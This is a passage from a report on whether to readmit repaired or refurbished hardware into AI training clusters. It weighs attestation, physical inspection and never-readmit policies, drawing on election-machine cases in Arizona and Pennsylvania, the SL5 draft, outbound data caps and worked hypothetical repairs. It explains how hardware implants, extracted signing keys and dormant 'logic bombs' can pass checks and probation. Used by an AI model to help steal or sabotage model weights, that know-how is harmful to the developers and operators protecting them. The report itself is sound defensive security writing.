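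A stricter policy also requires a physical examination. The argument for this is that repair gives an attacker the access needed to defeat attestation, for example by fitting an interposer or extracting a signing key. An attacker would then have to get past both checks. If each check missed half of all alterations (an assumed figure) and the misses were independent, a quarter would get past both. In practice, a capable attacker would choose an attack that both miss, such as stealing a key, which may leave no physical trace.

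The strictest policy is never to readmit a unit that has left custody. Its supporters argue that no examination can rule out a well-made implant, and that the price of a replacement is known while the loss from a stolen or sabotaged model could be enormous. The policy also leaves staff little room to make exceptions when a training run is behind schedule. An attacker gains much less from altering a unit in a workshop if it will never return to the cluster.

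A simple calculation shows where the policies disagree. Let *p* be the chance that someone altered the returned unit, *m* the chance that the checks miss the alteration, and *L* the loss if an altered unit enters the cluster. Let *q* be the chance that a new replacement has an alteration that acceptance misses, and *C* the extra cost of buying it. Rejecting the returned unit is worthwhile if

(*pm* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

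Assume that *L* is $10 billion, *C* is $300,000 and *q* is zero. Rejection then pays if the checks miss an alteration in more than about one in 33,000 returned units. At 3,300 returns a year, that threshold is one missed alteration per decade. If *L* were only $100 million, the operator would have to expect about ten a year for rejection to pay.

The policies are hard to choose between mainly because nobody can measure *p* that precisely. People who favour attestation alone think physical tampering is too rare to justify looking for it. Those who also want an examination think it would reduce *m* considerably. Those who favour the strictest policy assume that *m* stays high whatever the operator does, and that *q* is much smaller than *pm*.

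That last assumption needs more scrutiny than the others, because a new tray also comes by courier from a factory the operator does not control. If the vendor sends a refurbished unit instead, an operator following the strictest policy has to reject that as well. The policy can also use up more than a quarter of the cluster's GPUs a year if the operator replaces a whole tray for every GPU fault.

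### Election equipment in Arizona and Pennsylvania

Officials in two US states applied the strictest policy to voting equipment after outside reviews of the 2020 presidential election. In Arizona, Republicans in the state Senate subpoenaed Maricopa County's machines and gave them to contractors led by the company Cyber Ninjas. In a May 2021 letter, *Subpoenaed Election Equipment* (Hobbs, 2021), Arizona's secretary of state urged the county never to use those machines again.

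Hobbs argued that nobody could tell whether anyone had altered the machines. The observers she designated could not stay with the equipment throughout, and the contractors had not provided a continuous video feed of the area where they kept it. A forensic laboratory could examine the machines at great expense but could not guarantee finding every problem, so machines generally do not return to service even after such an examination. If the county planned to reuse the machines, she would consider decertifying them, which would bar them from elections.

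Hobbs wrote that the experts she consulted, including the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), unanimously advised replacement. Talking Points Memo's *Maricopa County Will Ditch Voting Machines Analyzed In ‘Audit’ Of 2020 Election* reports that a CISA spokesperson publicly called replacement the safest practice when custody has been compromised, but left that judgment to election officials. Hobbs's demand covered only the machines that had left the county's custody, and the county could keep using the rest, according to Fronteras Desk's *Hobbs Says Subpoenaed Maricopa County Voting Equipment No Longer Usable*.

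The county complied and ordered 385 ballot counters for polling places, nine central counters and the hardware to manage them. This raised its contract from $6.1 million to $9.0 million (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Maricopa County replaced election equipment following controversial audit*), an increase of about $7,400 per counting machine. The county had leased the old machines, so it also agreed to buy them from the vendor, and it sought reimbursement from the Senate (KYMA's *Maricopa County seeks reimbursement for new voting machines* (2021)).

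An accuracy test is a diagnostic, and it cannot settle whether someone has added code that stays inactive until an election. Stone reports in *Maricopa County commits nearly $3M to replace voting equipment after audit* that Jack Sellers, the chairman of the county's board, complained that the discarded machines were "perfectly good" and had passed every accuracy test since 2019. He may well have been right about the machines, but passing those tests could not establish it.

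The Pennsylvania case is closer to a technician's on-site visit. Fulton County let a software company, Wake TSI, examine its voting system in December 2020, and the company copied entire hard drives. It had agreed not to "disturb or manipulate" any equipment, and county staff watched it at all times, according to the county's elections director in WITF's *Pennsylvania decertifies Fulton County's voting system after audit* (2021).

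The state decertified the system anyway. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2021) wrote to the county that equipment should remain under the county's full control after acceptance testing. The company had no expertise in election technology, and neither the county, the vendor nor the state could verify that the affected components were safe. Swenson confirms in *Did Pennsylvania decertify voting machines because of what an audit found?* that the state acted because of the access itself, not because of any problem the company found.

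Fulton County sued, arguing that it had followed the guidance in force at the time and that the state should have re-examined the machines and allowed an appeal before the decertification took effect (WITF's *Pennsylvania county sues over decertified voting system* (2021)). A state court ruled 6–1 that the state had the authority to decertify machines and did not have to reimburse the county, which had by then replaced them, according to WHYY's *Court sides with state over Pennsylvania county’s handling of voting machines*. The ruling did not establish that the machines were unsafe.

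An operator can still learn from the county's two objections and avoid facing them. Technicians and escorts should know before a visit which actions will break custody. Staff who disagree with a rejection should be able to present further evidence while the unit waits in quarantine.

These cases only partly support the strictest policy. Maricopa County replaced 394 counting machines once, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has several thousand returns every year. Election officials also have to convince voters who distrust the result, which gives them a reason to replace machines that are probably sound. On the other hand, officials can recount paper ballots if a machine miscounts, whereas a developer cannot recover model weights that someone has copied.

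### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit that works with engineers from AI laboratories, data-center operators and government specialists. It is named after Security Level 5, a standard of protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

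Version 0.1 of the draft (March 2026) has no rule for readmitting repaired hardware and no section on maintenance. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it states that most controls in existing high-security standards are also necessary. An operator therefore cannot treat this omission as permission to readmit hardware unchecked.

Several of its requirements do apply to returned units. Before accepting AI accelerators, an operator has to test a sample to confirm that the host computer cannot read the accelerator's isolated memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The NIST control behind this requirement also covers assessments before a modification, and a depot repair is arguably a modification. For repairs, testing every returned tray would be better than testing a sample.

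The draft also adopts NIST's supply-chain guidance on physical inspection. According to *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, a third-party copy of that guidance on myctrl.tools, contracts with suppliers and, where relevant, their subcontractors should include inspection requirements. For repairs, such a contract could require the workshop to inspect and photograph each tray before shipping it.

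A vendor's technician needs a continuous escort with the highest clearance, and staff have to log everything the technician does. Two authorized people must be present in the protected area at all times.

Together, these requirements are closest to the policy that combines attestation with physical examination. The draft does not treat attestation by today's chips as sufficient. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment in the server's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Later chips may justify more reliance on attestation, but manufacturers need years to design the necessary features, and trays already in service will not gain them.

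### Containment

Containment reduces the harm an undetected implant can do, so it helps under all three policies. The returned unit first goes on an isolated test network, where it can reach neither the cluster nor the internet. Its BMC port has to be on this network too. Staff can set up an imitation name server and time server and log every address the unit tries to contact. The log would quickly expose a refurbished switch that tries to contact its previous owner's management server.

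After these tests, the unit can go on probation, doing useful but non-secret work while software records its traffic and results. Staff can run the same calculation on a trusted unit and compare the answers, provided the software performs the operations in the same order on both.

Limiting outbound traffic is the most dependable form of containment. The SL5 draft requires hardware to cap the flow of data out of the area holding the weights, so that stealing them would take too long even if nobody noticed. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the cap is one megabit per second (both assumed), copying them would take about 93 days. A cap one-tenth as high would raise this to two and a half years.

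According to the draft, this works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave. The draft proposes reducing that data by combining results inside the protected area before sending them out, but it does not yet specify a limit. A cap also does not protect against sabotage or the theft of small secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key could leave in less than a millisecond at one megabit per second.

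### Why a dormant implant can pass probation

An implant can stay inactive during probation and wait for a date, a number of operating hours, a remote command, or traffic from thousands of other GPUs, which a test network cannot easily imitate. NIST calls malicious code of this kind a "logic bomb" and recommends relying on other controls where detection fails.

If an implant contacts its owner at random moments, on average once every 90 days, the chance of at least one attempt during a 30-day probation is 1 − e^(−30/90), or 28% (both periods are assumed). If the implant waits 60 days before its first attempt, the chance is zero. One of the devices the NSA intercepted made contact only after several months.

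Extending probation keeps more GPUs on lesser work, and an attacker can adapt to it with almost no effort. With nine trays returning each day, a 30-day probation would keep 270 trays with 2,160 GPUs on lesser work, about 2% of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Doubling the period would double that share, and an attacker could respond by changing one number in the implant's code.

Probation still helps find problems that nobody is trying to hide, such as recurring faults and forgotten accounts. Completing probation is weak evidence that a unit has no implant, so the limit on its outbound traffic should stay in place afterwards.

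### A GPU tray back from a depot

In this hypothetical case with assumed numbers, an operator sends away a tray with eight GPUs and eight network cards and gets it back after 14 days. Staff recorded the tray's parts, firmware and physical state before it left. The workshop reports that it replaced the fifth GPU and updated the firmware on every network card.

Staff connect the tray to a test server on the isolated network and compare it with the record.

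| Claim | Evidence | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Seven GPUs and all the network cards prove that they hold the same keys as before. The new GPU's key matches the one the vendor sent separately. | Whether the board underneath is the original, since it has only a serial number |
| Configuration | The only difference is the new GPU. | Whether there are extra parts that report nothing |
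| Firmware | All 16 components attest, but one network card still has the old version. | Whether the workshop extracted a signing key, and whether code outside the reports has changed |
| Physical state | Photographs, X-rays and electrical measurements differ only around the fifth GPU. | Whether someone altered the inside of a chip or hid a small circuit near the GPUs' power supply |
| Function | The tray passes diagnostics and a stress test. | What it does under conditions the tests did not include |

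The old firmware is genuine, and the workshop's explanation that one update failed is plausible. Staff save a copy of the old firmware, install the approved version and request a new attestation. The new attestation matches, and every difference now has an explanation.

For a company that trains models of modest value, this evidence is enough to readmit the tray fully after a probation period. A developer that expects a state to target its weights might reasonably restrict the same tray to public models, because the evidence does not rule out the attacks a state would attempt, and the developer would lose more if the tray were compromised.

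X-rays and electrical measurements are worth paying for only if some result could change the decision, so a developer that would restrict every tray from a depot regardless of the findings can skip them.

### A refurbished replacement switch

In this example, a vendor replaces a failed switch with a refurbished one, and the operator has ten days to return the failed one, as under Cisco's terms. The other numbers are assumed. An accepted spare is already carrying the traffic, so the replacement is not urgent.

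| Check | Claim it supports | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The serial number matches the vendor's separate message | Identity | What happened to the switch under its previous owner |
| Staff read and rewrite the boot chip from outside, then install a verified operating system | Firmware | Code in chips that the reader cannot reach |
| Staff compare the board with three accepted switches of the same model | Configuration and physical state | Whether a memory chip with different markings belongs there |
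| The switch carries full test traffic for 48 hours | Function | What it does with real traffic or after a long delay |

The memory chip could be a legitimate revision, as may have been true of the Catalyst switches F-Secure examined. The operator has no earlier record of this switch for comparison, so staff ask the vendor for the revision history and keep the switch in quarantine until day eight. The old switch also stays on site until then.

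If the vendor documents the change, the operator can readmit the switch, though the evidence for the chip is then mostly the vendor's word. If the vendor has no record by day eight, the operator rejects the switch, removes its own configuration and credentials, and sends it back with a written explanation. Without the explanation, the vendor might send the switch to another customer. If the chip is connected to something it should not be, the operator should keep the switch for a laboratory to examine and negotiate the return later.

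Switches seldom fail, so rejecting a doubtful one is inexpensive, and a bad switch could affect every server connected to it if readmitted. Encryption between servers would prevent the switch from reading their traffic, but the switch could still delay or drop data.

### A server opened on site

In the last case, a vendor's technician replaces one network card in the operator's repair room. The work is assumed to take 90 minutes. Staff have removed the drives, the technician uses the operator's laptop, and the new card comes from the accepted spare pool. An escort who knows the hardware watches throughout.

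The server never left the building, and its TPM proves it still holds the same key, which supports the server's identity. The parts list shows one new card, whose serial number matches the spare pool's withdrawal record. Attestation supports the claim about firmware, and staff also read the BMC's flash chip from outside because the technician could have accessed the chip. Photographs from before and after the repair show no other change, and the stress test suggests that the server works.

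The operator still has no proof that the escort is honest and missed nothing. Most of the evidence about the rest of the server comes from its baseline and the escort's presence. The operator can fully readmit that part with less examination than the GPU tray needed.

Suppose the escort left for 20 minutes while the case was open. That is long enough to fit an interposer in a memory slot or extract a signing key. The test results have not changed, but the operator can no longer rely on the baseline for any part the technician could reach. Staff quarantine the server and remove its processor from the list of those whose attestations they accept. They then inspect the memory slots, reread the flash chips, and review any camera footage of those 20 minutes. If the footage clearly shows that the technician stayed away from the open case throughout, the operator can restore the processor to the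 list and readmit the server. Without such footage, the operator should give the server only less sensitive work, even if its attestation is clean.
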